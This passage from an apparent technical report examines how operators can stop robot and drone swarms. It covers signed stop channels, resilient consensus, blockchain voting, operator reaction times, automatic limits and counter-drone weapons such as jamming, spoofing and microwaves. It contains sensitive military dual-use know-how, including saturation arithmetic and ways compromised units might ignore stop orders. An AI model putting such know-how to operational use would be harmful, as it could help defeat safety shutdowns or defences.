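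Letting one unit take over another's task can sometimes help the operator stop the swarm. If a drone relaying messages over a ridge lands and another replaces it, a stop order can still reach the units on the far side. A designer may therefore want units to take over communication tasks but not the mission itself. A unit that stops on command must then announce that the operator has cancelled its task, so that the others don't take it over.

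### Consensus that discards outliers

Plain averaging has the opposite weakness, because a single stuck unit can pull all the others to its value. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, propose an alternative called W-MSR, in which each robot ignores its most extreme neighbours. The designer chooses a number F, the most faulty neighbours that a robot should be able to tolerate. At each step, every robot does the following:

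1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values higher than its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest of the values below its own.
3. It averages its own value with those that remain.

Suppose F is 1 and a robot is moving at speed 10. Its three neighbours report speeds of 10, 10 and 0, because one of them has obeyed a stop order. The robot discards the 0, averages the other two values with its own speed, and keeps moving at 10. If two neighbours have stopped, it can discard only one of the zeros, so it slows to 6.7. The table gives the robot's speed after one step, with equal weights for all the values it keeps.

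| Stopped neighbours, out of three | Plain averaging | W-MSR, F = 1 | W-MSR, F = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

LeBlanc and colleagues prove that, as long as no robot has more than F faulty neighbours, the values of the normal robots never leave the range they started in. This guarantee prevents a hacked robot from dragging a flock off course. But if the normal robots are moving at speeds between 8 and 12, it also prevents stopped neighbours from slowing any of them below 8.

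Many robots can stop without slowing the rest if the stopped ones are spread out. Suppose 99 robots form a ring, each hearing only the robot on either side, with F set to 1. If every third robot stops, each moving robot has one stopped neighbour and one moving neighbour. It discards the stopped neighbour's zero, so the 33 stopped robots don't slow the other 66.

Another example from the same work shows that a partial halt can be permanent even in a well-connected group. Eight robots form two groups of four. Each robot hears all three others in its own group and two in the other group, and F is 2. If one group starts with one value and the other with a different value, every robot discards both values from the other group and no robot ever changes its own, even though none is faulty. If the values are speeds of 0 and 10, four robots remain stopped and four keep moving indefinitely.

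W-MSR guarantees that the robots will agree despite up to F faulty ones only if the network has enough direct links between different parts of the group. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) applies the method to robots and offers a simpler test of whether the links are sufficient, based on how many neighbours each normal robot has. Better links help when the normal robots start with different values, but they do not help a few stopped robots stop the rest, because the robots still agree on a speed within the normal range.

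Robots can also resist persuasion by changing their opinions slowly. In *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem*, Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi (2022) simulated robots that update their opinion each time they hear another, giving 90% of the weight to their current opinion and 10% to the new one. They trained robots to adjust these weights to resist false reports but found no significant improvement, and suggest that the slow averaging may already provide some protection. A robot that learned of a stop order this way would be slow to accept it. If it firmly held that it should continue, it would have to hear "stop" seven times in a row before its opinion moved more than halfway.

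### A stop channel that no vote can override

These results are a problem for stopping only if the robots treat a stop order as one more value to average. A designer can instead give stop orders their own channel and have each unit stop when it receives a valid order there, whatever its neighbours are doing. The Kilobots' overhead transmitter and the Army's kill switch both bypass the coordination between robots in this way. LeBlanc and colleagues study how robots agree on a number, and their proofs don't rule out such an override.

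Anyone who can send a valid message on the channel that carries stop orders can stop the whole swarm. A false stop occurs when a unit obeys an order that no authorised person gave, and a refused stop occurs when it rejects a genuine order. If units obey any message containing the word "stop", they will never refuse a genuine order, but a stranger with a transmitter can halt them. Requiring stronger proof that an order is authorised makes orders harder to forge but creates more ways for a genuine one to fail.

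The usual proof is a digital signature, a number that the operator's equipment calculates from the message and a secret key. If someone changes the message, the signature no longer matches. Every drone stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them, so capturing a drone does not let anyone sign orders to the others, as it might if the operator and all the drones shared one password. A drone can also check a relayed order without having to trust the neighbour that passed it on, although a hacked neighbour can still fail to relay the order.

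A signature alone does not prevent replay, in which someone records a genuine order and transmits it again later, because the copy's signature is still valid. The operator's equipment can include a time or a serial number in the signed message, and each drone can reject orders that are too old or whose number is no higher than the last one it accepted. Either check can also make a drone refuse a genuine stop order. If orders expire after 30 seconds, a drone whose clock is two minutes fast will reject all of them. If a back-up station starts numbering at 41 when the drones have already accepted order 57, they will reject its first 17 orders. Engineers should therefore test the back-up station by using it to stop the drones, just as they should test a lost-link rule by cutting the link.

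### Approval by several people

Requiring several people to sign a stop order makes it harder for one thief or disgruntled employee to stop the swarm, but it also makes the order depend on more people being available. Suppose a swarm has three supervisors, and each, independently of the others, has a 1% chance of having their key stolen and a 5% chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves have enough keys for a false stop | Chance that too few supervisors are available |
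|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring two signatures out of three looks like a good compromise on these invented figures, but the choice depends on what stopping does. Farm robots can usually stand still in a field, so a false stop wastes some time and one signature should be enough. The Army's kill switch makes drones crash, so a forged order could injure people. A designer could let any one supervisor pause a swarm but require two to cut the power. Resuming should need at least as many signatures as stopping, or a thief with one key could cancel a genuine halt. An attacker could also repeat even a harmless pause until the batteries run down.

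The supervisors' failures may not be independent either. If all three use the same phone network and it fails, a rule that requires any one signature is no better than a rule that requires all three.

### Compromised units and the token economy

A signature proves where an order came from, but it cannot make a compromised unit obey. A unit is compromised if a fault or an attack makes it send false information or disobey. Wise and colleagues list examples from earlier research, including robots that get in the way of others, report the opposite of what they observe, or pretend to be another member of the swarm. Such a unit could also confirm, with its own valid signature, that it had stopped, and then keep going. One way to stop it is with separate hardware, like the Army's kill module.

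Another approach is to let the swarm deal with its own compromised members. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo tested this with up to 24 small wheeled robots in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023). The robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on what share was white. The correct answer was 25%, but up to nine of the 24 robots always reported 0%. With nine such robots, a plain average would be about 15.6%.

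The robots kept their reports on a blockchain, a shared record that every robot stores and that no single robot can secretly change. Each robot had to pay 40 digital tokens to submit an estimate. Software on the blockchain rejected estimates too far from the swarm's current figure. It refunded the robots whose estimates it accepted and divided the other robots' tokens among them. If it accepted 13 estimates and rejected three, for instance, each of the 13 robots gained about nine of the 120 forfeited tokens. All robots also received a small basic income, but the payments became rarer over time, so robots that kept sending bad estimates ran out of tokens.

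The method worked well for this task. In the physical experiments, which the team ran five times for each setting, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points even with nine compromised robots. But the "neutralised" robots had not halted. They had only lost the ability to submit estimates, and they still had power and kept driving. In an armed swarm, a drone that the others ignored could still fire its weapon.

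The same method could also silence robots that were right to stop. Suppose the swarm used it to agree on a speed, and a genuine stop order reached only six of the 24 robots. If those six reported a speed of zero, the software might reject their reports as outliers and take their tokens. Strobel and colleagues did not test this, or any other stop order from outside the swarm. In a 2023 Robohub article of the same title, the researchers present the ability to neutralise harmful robots "without human intervention" as an advantage. That is true when the majority is right, but people most need a stop order to work when most of the robots are wrong. An attacker who controls more than half of the robots can also control the shared record.

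A blockchain is too slow for an emergency stop. The robots waited at least 15 seconds between additions to the blockchain, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 300 metres in that time. Strobel and colleagues suggest using the blockchain for safety-critical information while each robot handles time-critical information itself. A stop order is both, so it would need a separate channel even in a swarm that used a blockchain for everything else.

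The overhead of blockchain defences is a weaker objection than it used to be. Wise and colleagues criticised an earlier blockchain defence for slowing agreement, demanding too much computing power and making messages 40 times larger. Strobel and colleagues used a less demanding type of blockchain, which needed less than 1% of the robots' Wi-Fi capacity in simulations with 120 robots.

### Robots that vote each other out

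The token experiment had a fixed list of robots. In an open swarm, robots can join or leave during a mission, so an attacker can keep adding compromised ones. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues let the robots vote on which members to remove. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose voting rules run as software on a blockchain.

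In the same tile task, the robots checked one another's estimates about every eight minutes. If at least half of the eligible robots, and no fewer than five, proposed a removal, each eligible robot submitted a list of suspects. The software then removed any robot that appeared on at least half of the lists and had at least five votes. The researchers compared requiring new robots to contribute one valid estimate before they could vote with requiring ten.

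In the hardest test, a stream of compromised robots joined 12 honest ones, with two more arriving for every robot removed. When newcomers could vote after making one estimate, they voted out honest robots, and compromised robots made up as much as 100% of the swarm. When newcomers had to make ten estimates first, the compromised share still reached 80% but fell below a third in the last 15 minutes. The researchers had stopped adding compromised robots by then, so it is unclear whether the swarm could have recovered under continued attack. They ran each setting ten times in simulation but only once with real robots, starting with eight.

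The time needed for a vote is again a problem for stopping. A robot that turned hostile just after a check could remain in the swarm for more than nine minutes, including the wait for the next check and at least 75 seconds of voting. After a vote to remove it, the other robots ignore it and it is supposed to leave the swarm, but a robot that disobeys other instructions may not leave when told.

The rule for detecting suspects would also work badly during a partial halt. It treats three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, and the researchers found that it sometimes removed honest robots that had come to agree. Robots that had obeyed the same stop order would all report a speed of zero, which is the kind of pattern the rule flags.

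A partial halt could disable the voting system. Only the original 12 robots could add blocks to the blockchain, and each had to wait for at least seven more blocks before adding another. If an operator landed and switched off six of them, soon none of the remaining six would be allowed to add a block. Zakir and colleagues observed a similar stall when compromised robots voted out too many honest ones, which prevented any further removals. A stop order that needed a vote on the same blockchain would have stalled as well.

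Zakir and colleagues propose that people set the rules in advance, including the conditions for an emergency pause and the actions that need human signatures, while the robots vote on routine matters. They also discuss a compulsory delay before any rule change takes effect, so that a supervisor can reject a malicious one. The delay makes sense for rule changes, but an emergency pause should take effect immediately. The experiments did not include human voters or an emergency pause.

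They also consider letting a small trusted group of robots jointly approve removals. As with joint approval by people, the signers could collude to remove honest members or protect compromised ones.

### Steering a swarm with a minority

Some swarms are much easier to influence than one that uses W-MSR. In *Controlling Robot Swarm Aggregation through a Minority of Informed Robots*, Sion, Reina and colleagues (2022) simulated groups of 50 and 100 robots wandering around an arena with two resting places, one black and one white. Each "informed" robot would rest at only one of the two places and never leave it, while the others would rest at either.

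Every two seconds, an ordinary resting robot left its place with probability 0.5e^(−2.25n), where n is the number of resting robots nearby. The chance of leaving was 50% for a robot on its own, about 5% with one resting neighbour and about 0.6% with two. Robots therefore tended to stay where others had already settled, and the informed robots determined where that was. When about 30% of the robots were informed, the group split between the two places in roughly the proportions the researchers wanted.

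Sion and colleagues also summarise an influential 2005 study of animal groups by Iain Couzin and others, which found that larger groups need a smaller proportion of informed members to guide them with the same accuracy. An operator who could reach only 30 of 100 drones might therefore be able to use them to lead most of the others to a landing site.

This would be a slow and incomplete way to halt a swarm. Each trial lasted 30,000 seconds, more than eight hours, and the researchers counted the robots only at the end. In separate trials with 100 robots, none of them informed, the group still gathered at one of the two places, but a median of four robots were not resting at the end. The resting robots had not halted either, because an ordinary robot could leave at any time. The researchers did not test stop orders, hostile robots or physical machines.

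Ordinary robots in this design cannot tell which of their neighbours are informed, so a compromised minority could probably steer them as well as an uncompromised one. A designer could require informed robots to prove their authority with a signed message from the operator. But if the other robots can check such a message, the informed robots can pass on a signed stop order for the others to obey directly.

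## Whether a person can decide in time

The fourth premise is that people may decide too late to stop the swarm. Even if every unit receives and obeys a stop order, it does not help if the operator sends it after the harm is done. Whether people decide in time depends on how long they need and how much the swarm can do in the meantime.

### A stop-latency timeline

Stop latency has five parts: noticing, understanding, deciding, delivering the order and physically stopping. The table gives illustrative times for drones flying at 20 metres per second. Only the delivery time of 4 seconds is based on an earlier calculation, which was for a relay over 20 hops. Understanding and deciding share a row because it is hard to tell where one ends and the other begins.

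| Stage | Time | Distance covered | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 s | 200 m | 200 m |
| Understanding and deciding | 15 s | 300 m | 500 m |
| Delivering the order | 4 s | 80 m | 580 m |
| Physically stopping | 3 s | up to 60 m | up to 640 m |

In these 32 seconds, a drone may cover up to 640 metres, or about 610 if it brakes steadily at the end. The operator takes 25 of those seconds. Halving the operator's time would save 250 metres, compared with 40 metres for halving the radio network's.

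Whether 32 seconds is too long depends on what is nearby. A drone that turns towards a crowd 300 metres away gets there in 15 seconds, while the operator is still working out what is happening. If the drone is mapping a forest with nobody within two kilometres, the operator has more than enough time. Planners can therefore compensate for slow decisions by keeping a swarm far from people, unless it has to work among them.

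Expiring permissions do little to help a slow operator. If the operator takes 25 seconds to decide to stop renewing a 30-second permission, the drones may not come to rest until 58 seconds after the trouble began, and could fly 1,160 metres in that time. A permission would save time only if the operator had to renew it by hand, because the swarm would then stop if the operator was distracted. But the operator would have to press a button 120 times an hour, and would probably soon start pressing it without looking at the screen.

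### Reading the behaviour of a group

A single drone that goes wrong usually does something visibly odd, but a swarm can go wrong while every unit in it looks normal. For example, 60 delivery drones caught in a storm might each divert to the nearest open ground, which for all of them is the same school playing field. If each has enough battery, a clear path and a permitted place to land, software that checks the drones one at a time will find no fault. San Francisco's stalled robotaxis had a similar problem, since each car had a defensible reason to stop.

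Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how a swarm's behaviour arises from the rules its individual robots follow. An operator who sees an odd pattern may therefore be unable to tell whether it comes from a fault, an attack or the rules working as intended in an unusual place.

The operator also usually sees a summary, because nobody can follow 100 drones one by one, and a summary can hide a fault. Suppose the screen shows only the centre of the group. If half of the drones fly east and half fly west at 20 metres per second, they are 400 metres apart after ten seconds, but the centre has not moved, so the swarm appears to be still. Also showing how spread out the drones are would reveal the split at once, but someone has to think of each such measure beforehand.

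Showing every drone can increase an operator's workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note that heatmaps and other summaries can reduce it, but that operators often still need to look at individual robots to diagnose a fault. Their experiments tested how well people keep track of a whole group. In an online experiment, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished two to four seconds into each clip. At the end, the participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

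People's accuracy hardly changed when the swarm grew or shrank by two drones from one clip to the next. When it grew by eight or more, they were less accurate than with a swarm that had stayed the same size. After a small reduction, people tended to find the swarm at least as hard to watch as one that had been that size all along, as though some of the earlier effort had carried over. This effect disappeared after larger reductions. If it also occurs outside the laboratory, an operator who has just landed two of 20 drones may get little relief from having fewer to watch.

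The experiments provide little evidence about whether an operator could notice a problem within the 10 seconds allowed, because participants answered only after the clip had ended. They also knew that exactly one drone would vanish every time. A real operator may watch for hours without knowing whether anything will go wrong, and would probably be slower. However, Hunt and colleagues point out that software could report a missing drone immediately. Detecting the playing-field problem is harder to automate, because the software may not have been programmed to treat 60 drones in one field as too many.

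### Neglect benevolence

Operators who notice something odd may have a good reason to leave the swarm alone for a while. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) studied this in an experiment where 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square in search of 40 targets. The operator broadcast a heading, which each robot misread by a random amount. The robots then corrected most of the error by averaging their headings with their neighbours' every two seconds.

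Each new heading from the operator brought new errors. If the robots need ten seconds, or five rounds of averaging, to settle, an operator who changes the heading every six seconds never lets them finish. A swarm may do better if the operator leaves it alone until its behaviour has stabilised, a benefit that Walker and colleagues call "neglect benevolence".

In one version of the task, messages took ten seconds to travel in each direction. Participants then gave about 18 heading orders on average instead of 28, and the robots stayed better connected to each other. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence, since the delay made people wait. But the same participants found only 16.7 targets on average, compared with 19.9 without the delay, which weakens that support. Waiting kept the group together but did not make up for out-of-date information. A display that predicted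 the robots' positions raised the average to 18.9, not significantly different from the result without the delay.

In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined neglect benevolence, proved that it exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best moment to send a command. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people can learn to come close to the best timing. Displays showing the values the robots were converging on could improve people's performance.

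Neglect benevolence mostly does not apply to emergency stops. In the 2012 experiment, the stop command told the robots to stop their motors. The robots did not have to agree on anything, so there was no error to average out and no benefit in waiting. Walker and colleagues did not study the timing of that command. For drones flying at 20 metres per second, waiting ten seconds for the group to settle would just add 200 metres to the distance each one travels.

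A recall is different because the units have to keep coordinating after they receive it. If drones must agree on a route home, an operator who changes the landing site every few seconds could keep them in the air longer. The sensible approach is to send the first recall immediately and then leave it unchanged. Neglect benevolence could also slow the first stage of the timeline. A swarm looks disorderly for a while after any new command, and an operator who has learned to wait for it to settle may mistake a real fault for this normal disorder.

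### One person and a hundred robots

The best evidence on how people cope with large numbers of real robots comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that held six field exercises at military training sites built to resemble towns. Teams led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman developed competing systems. At the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one person controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, according to the Northrop Grumman team's own account, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023).

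Such numbers are possible because the robots need little attention. Researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a measure called fan-out, which Taranta and colleagues describe:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

If each robot needs 5 seconds of an operator's attention and can then work alone for 95 seconds before its performance drops too far, one person can handle 20 robots. In an emergency in which every robot needs constant attention, one person can handle only one. A person in charge of 174 robots can therefore stop them quickly only by giving one order to the whole group.

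The other team, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. The operator worked indoors, out of sight of the swarm, and used a virtual-reality headset to assign tasks such as inspecting the outside of a building. The researchers recorded the operator's workload during twelve shifts, four of which used only simulated vehicles. Every five seconds, software estimated workload on a scale from 0 to 100, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

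Only 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates reached that level. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reports that operators were overloaded 3% of the time, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. This is good evidence that trained people can run such a swarm, but weaker evidence on whether they could stop one in time.

No spell of overload lasted longer than 4 minutes 15 seconds, but some came when the operator most needed to understand what was happening. On 16 November, an operator launched as many of 91 real vehicles as possible in front of visiting dignitaries. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the workload estimates were in overload. The highest estimate came while the operator was trying to work out which drones were stuck above the launch area, and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been disabled by simulated enemies. The day's longest overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds,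 while the operator was working out how many vehicles were still active. People can still act when overloaded, and this operator did. But if emergencies cause overload, an operator is much more likely to be overloaded during one than the 3% average suggests.

Several features of the study make it hard to generalise. There were only two operators, and both had helped to develop the system. Someone who had only taken a training course might well have struggled more. The operators could not use an eye tracker with the headset, so Adams and colleagues took the visual part of the workload from a model of a person supervising one large drone, though one of the operators considered vision the biggest part of the job. The figure of 100 also needs qualifying. On 16 November, the operator used 103 different vehicles over the shift, but at least 12 were simulated, and they were not all moving at once.

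None of the estimates showed underload, the state in which a person has so little to do that attention drifts, which is unsurprising in a busy exercise. A guard supervising a patrol swarm through an uneventful night would face underload, and could take longer than 10 seconds to notice a fault.

An incident on 17 November shows how long it can take to start a recall. Wind gusts reached 45 kilometres per hour, and the communications network had failed repeatedly. At 13:31, the operator launched a mission with 81 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones, but no position data reached the display. Almost immediately, drones of one older model began to fall. Team members asked the operator to recall them, but the operator could not issue orders until the data returned, and did not start trying until 13:37.

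The recall therefore began about six minutes after the launch, more than ten times as long as the whole illustrative timeline. People were already asking for a recall while the system was still unable to send one, so slow decision-making was not the main cause. Communication problems also made people slower to notice what was happening. At another point in the exercise, the position data was at least half a minute out of date, but the team kept assigning tasks. "We were flying blind," one operator said. Data that is 30 seconds old would extend the illustrative timeline to 62 seconds and 1,240 metres.

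Both operators also found it hard work to pick out individual vehicles. One recalled having to launch only simulated drones from a list that mixed them with real ones, knowing a mistake could endanger the safety crew. An operator who wants to stop 12 particular drones out of 100 may therefore need much longer than one who stops all 100. If pausing is safe, it makes sense to pause the whole group first and then release the other 88.

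Even an operator who understands the problem may hesitate. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on using swarms in emergencies, argues that meaningful control depends on what operators can see, how the system shows uncertainty, whether they can override it, and how their organisation judges their decisions. Concern about that judgement could easily delay a decision by seconds. On the visitors' day at Fort Campbell, the goal was to keep as many vehicles as possible moving for half an hour, and the operator's stress rating shortly before the start was the highest on the scale. Nobody needed to stop the swarm that morning, but an operator in that position would have had an obvious reason to wait for more evidence before stopping it.

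### Automatic stops

Software can avoid most of these delays. If each drone checks ten times a second whether it has crossed a boundary or exceeded a speed, and stops itself if so, the whole process takes just over 3 seconds, and the drone travels about 60 metres instead of 640. This check needs no radio link, and it works equally well when the operator is tired, overloaded or afraid of looking foolish. Limits can also apply to the group, such as a maximum number of drones over one field, but the drones then have to share information, which takes a little longer.

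The main objection to automatic stops is that they trigger when nothing is wrong. Suppose each drone produces one false alarm in 1,000 hours of flight. A swarm of 100 drones will have one every ten hours on average. If a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours of swarm flight, about 100 of every 101 alarms will be false. If any alarm stops the whole swarm, operators will be tempted to turn off the automatic stop.

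Designers can reduce false stops by letting one drone's alarm stop only that drone, and stopping the group only when two drones raise an alarm within a second of each other. If false alarms were independent, they would stop the group about once in 40 years of continuous flight. They often aren't, because one gust can push many drones past the same limit. The rule also leaves the rest of the swarm flying when the first drone to raise an alarm has detected a problem that affects them all.

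An automatic limit can do harm if the response to it is badly chosen. The leading explanation for why drones fell at Fort Campbell was that the wind tilted them further than their settings allowed, which made them stop trying to correct themselves. The team also considered a badly configured pressure sensor and a hardware fault.

Where units can wait safely, the best way to handle false alarms is to minimize the disruption they cause. An automatic limit can make the drones hover while the operator takes 15 seconds, or several minutes, to decide whether to recall them or let them continue. The drones then no longer travel 20 metres for every second the operator spends deciding. If a false alarm every ten hours caused one minute of hovering, the swarm would lose less than 0.2% of its flying time.

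Automatic limits that make drones hover work for surveying, farming and deliveries. They are much less attractive in combat, where a hovering drone is an easy target and an opponent who learns what triggers a limit can set it off on purpose. They also detect only problems that someone anticipated. A swarm flying in perfect order towards the wrong building might not trigger any of them, so a person would still have to decide whether to stop it, and may have a legal duty to cancel the attack.

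### Two opposing swarms

The argument for pausing first and deciding later is weakest when two hostile swarms meet. Operators have less time because two swarms flying towards each other at 20 metres per second each close the distance at 40 metres per second. If both operators need 32 seconds to stop their drones, the swarms must be at least 1,280 metres apart when the 32 seconds begin.

Stopping first may also be costly. In this invented example, each side has 100 drones, and the table shows how many one side loses.

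| | The other side stops | The other side continues |
|---|---|---|
| This side stops | 0 | 90 |
| This side continues | 10 | 50 |

Both sides do best if both stop. But a commander who stops while the other side continues loses 90 drones. A commander who continues loses 10 if the other side stops and 50 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the other side will stop, a commander loses 90(1 − *p*) drones on average by stopping and 10*p* + 50(1 − *p*) by continuing. Stopping is better only if *p* is above 0.8. Two commanders who would both like to stop will therefore fight if each is only 70% sure that the other will stop.

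The incentive to continue is stronger if there is something to win. If defeating a swarm that has stopped gains a position worth 30 drones, continuing is better whatever the other side does, and a promise to stop is not credible without a penalty for breaking it. If there is nothing to win, messages between the commanders can help by raising *p*, although, as with the two generals, they cannot guarantee that both sides stop.

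Taranta and colleagues mention a 2018 project in which two swarms of real drones fought each other for control of the air. At Fort Campbell, the two OFFSET teams also flew at the same time, but not as opponents. Each kept to its own half of the site, and the Raytheon team could see the other team's positions. One of Raytheon's operators said they had largely ignored the other swarm, which would be impossible in a battle.

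The figures in the table depend on what stopping involves. A drone that lands or hovers is helpless, but one that retreats while still able to defend itself gives up much less. The two sides could also withdraw in stages. If each pulls back ten drones at a time and waits to see the other do the same, neither risks more than a small part of its force by trusting the other. This takes longer than a single stop order, and each side must tell from a distance whether the other's drones are leaving or only regrouping. A mistake could restart the fighting and, between states, widen it.

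## Stopping a swarm by force or interference

If a stop order fails, the operator can still jam the swarm, damage its electronics or shoot it down. People facing someone else's swarm have to start with these methods, because its drones should reject a stranger's order. Force works even if the drones don't respond to commands, but it usually brings them down wherever they are.

### What each method acts on

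| Method | What it acts on | How many units at once | Harm it may cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio jamming | Links to the operator and between units | All those in range that use the jammed frequencies | Units follow their lost-link rules; other people's radios fail |
| False navigation signals | A unit's estimate of its position | Potentially all those in range that rely on the signals | Units fly somewhere unintended; other users get wrong positions |
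| High-power microwaves | Onboard electronics | All those in the beam | Units fall together; unprotected equipment nearby may break |
| Lasers | The body, battery, cameras or electronics | One, then the next | Wreckage falls; stray light can damage eyes |
| Guns | The body and rotors | Usually one; a shell that bursts in the air may hit several | Wreckage falls, and so do bullets or fragments |
| Nets and streamers | Rotors | One or a few | The unit falls, unless the net has a parachute |
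| Interceptor drones | The body or rotors, by collision, net or small charge | Usually one per interceptor | Both aircraft may fall |

Jamming and false navigation signals don't damage a drone, so neither stops it by itself. A jammed drone may land or continue its mission, depending on what it's programmed to do when it loses its control link, and armies are making drones more autonomous partly so that they can do the latter. A drone following false navigation signals also keeps flying, and if it's armed, it carries its weapon somewhere nobody chose.

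An operator who jams their own swarm may block the stop order too. It makes sense to try every other way of sending the order first, and to jam only if the swarm is programmed to end its flight when it loses contact.

A 2022 overview in the trade magazine European Security & Defence describes the network between the drones as an important weakness of swarms. Cutting the links can disrupt coordination, but drones that each have a target already may not need a network to reach it, so they could still attack individually.

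Some systems instead take over a drone's controls and land it in a chosen area. European Security & Defence reports that one such product, D-Fend's EnforceAir, can take over a drone in a few seconds and can deal with small groups of drones.

Damaging a drone doesn't always stop it either. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes an attack by two drones on al-Asad Airbase in Iraq on 17 October 2023. American forces shot one down and damaged the other, which still got through and injured several soldiers.

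### The saturation problem

Drones can saturate a defence by arriving faster than it can stop them, even if each one is easy to shoot down. For example, a defence that stops one drone every 5 seconds and never misses will stop 12 in a minute. If 50 arrive within that minute, 38 get through.

How many they can stop depends on how early they detect the swarm. If they detect it at distance *R*, the drones approach at speed *v*, the defenders take *t* seconds to identify them and decide, and each drone then takes *τ* seconds to stop, the number stopped is about

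(*R*/*v* − *t*) / *τ*

A swarm flying at 20 metres per second and detected 1,200 metres away reaches the defenders in a minute. If they spend 20 seconds of that identifying the drones and deciding what to do, they can stop only 8 out of 50. To stop all 50, they would need to detect the swarm 5.4 kilometres away. Small drones are hard to detect at that distance, and Pettyjohn and Campbell note that the radars used to aim air-defence weapons are poor at finding small objects that fly low and slowly.

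Adding weapons helps if they don't all aim at the same drones. With a full minute to fire, four of these defences could stop 48 of the 50. If each picked its targets at random, they would sometimes choose the same drone, and about five drones would get through instead of two. NATO worked on this kind of coordination at Baltic Trust, an exercise in Latvia in August 2026 with 650 people from 24 nations. Engineers used a common data format to let radars, jammers and command systems from different makers share what they detected (Eurasia Review, *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems*, 2026).

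Defenders can also run out of ammunition. A British officer quoted by Eurasia Review described a "deliberate attempt" to make armies use up their best interceptors on cheap drones. If each interceptor can hit only one drone, a launcher with 20 interceptors can stop at most 20 drones before it reloads, however early the warning comes.

A weapon that affects an area can stop several drones with each shot. The table assumes 12 shots in a minute, each of which stops the same number of drones.

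| Drones stopped per shot | Most that it can stop in a minute | Get through out of 50 | Get through out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 38 | 88 |
| 3 | 36 | 14 | 64 |
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Even an area weapon may fail to disable some drones. If a pulse covers all 50 drones in a swarm and each has an independent 95% chance of being disabled, two or three will probably keep flying, and the chance of stopping them all is about 8%. Pettyjohn and Campbell still consider high-power microwaves the technology most capable of defeating swarms. They also warn that American tests create false confidence in new defences, partly because they use unrealistic copies of enemy drones and test electromagnetic weapons crudely.

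### The Epirus microwave trial

The best-known public trial of an area weapon took place in August 2025 at Camp Atterbury, a National Guard base in Indiana. The American company Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas microwave weapon to US officials and representatives of nine allied countries. Epirus (2025) reports that the weapon disabled all 61 drones flown that day, including 49 with a single pulse.

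The other 12 drones flew in smaller tests. Leonidas stopped two groups of three that approached from opposite directions, then three drones at different distances. When two drones flew close together, it disabled the one an audience member chose, then the other. In another test, it brought down a single drone inside a safe zone marked out in advance.

The 61 drones are weaker evidence than 61 independent tests would be, because 49 of them faced the same pulse and, by Epirus's description, the whole day involved only seven separate engagements. Sixty-one independent successes would make a failure rate above 5% unlikely. But a weapon that failed in one engagement out of three would still succeed seven times in a row about 6% of the time.

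Epirus's announcement also omits the drones' distance, height and speed, and whether they coordinated. Distance matters because a microwave beam spreads out, so a drone twice as far away receives about a quarter of the energy. Epirus expects a newer version to more than double the range of the one it demonstrated, but without the original figure it is hard to estimate how much warning a defender would need. The company acknowledges that it had to work within the site's range restrictions and arranged the event for spectators. Axios said it was the only news outlet invited, according to the trade site Unmanned Airspace.

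The trial is good evidence that one pulse can bring down dozens of small drones under favourable conditions, but much weaker evidence of how well a pulse would work in bad weather, at long range or with little warning.

### Scarlet Dragon and other exercises

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used larger groups of drones at Scarlet Dragon, an exercise at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in September 2026. The Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, citing official material, reports that some scenarios combined groups of 50 and 100 drones with other airborne threats to strain the detection network. The Corps also tested a carrier drone that released smaller ones in flight. The defenders had to keep tracking the carrier, recognise the new drones and decide which to deal with first.

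Scarlet Dragon mainly tested detection. Infobae's *Qué es el ‘Scarlet Dragon’, el programa de EE.UU. para entrenar militares* (2026) reports that the exercise measured whether systems could locate many targets and pass the data to the units that would respond, and how long a soldier took to notice and report a threat. Those times would give a value for *t* in the formula above, but the public accounts don't include them, or the number of the 100 drones that the defences could have stopped. The Corps plans two more exercises in 2027 that will include weapons as well as sensors, according to Defense Daily's *Scarlet Dragon 26.3*.

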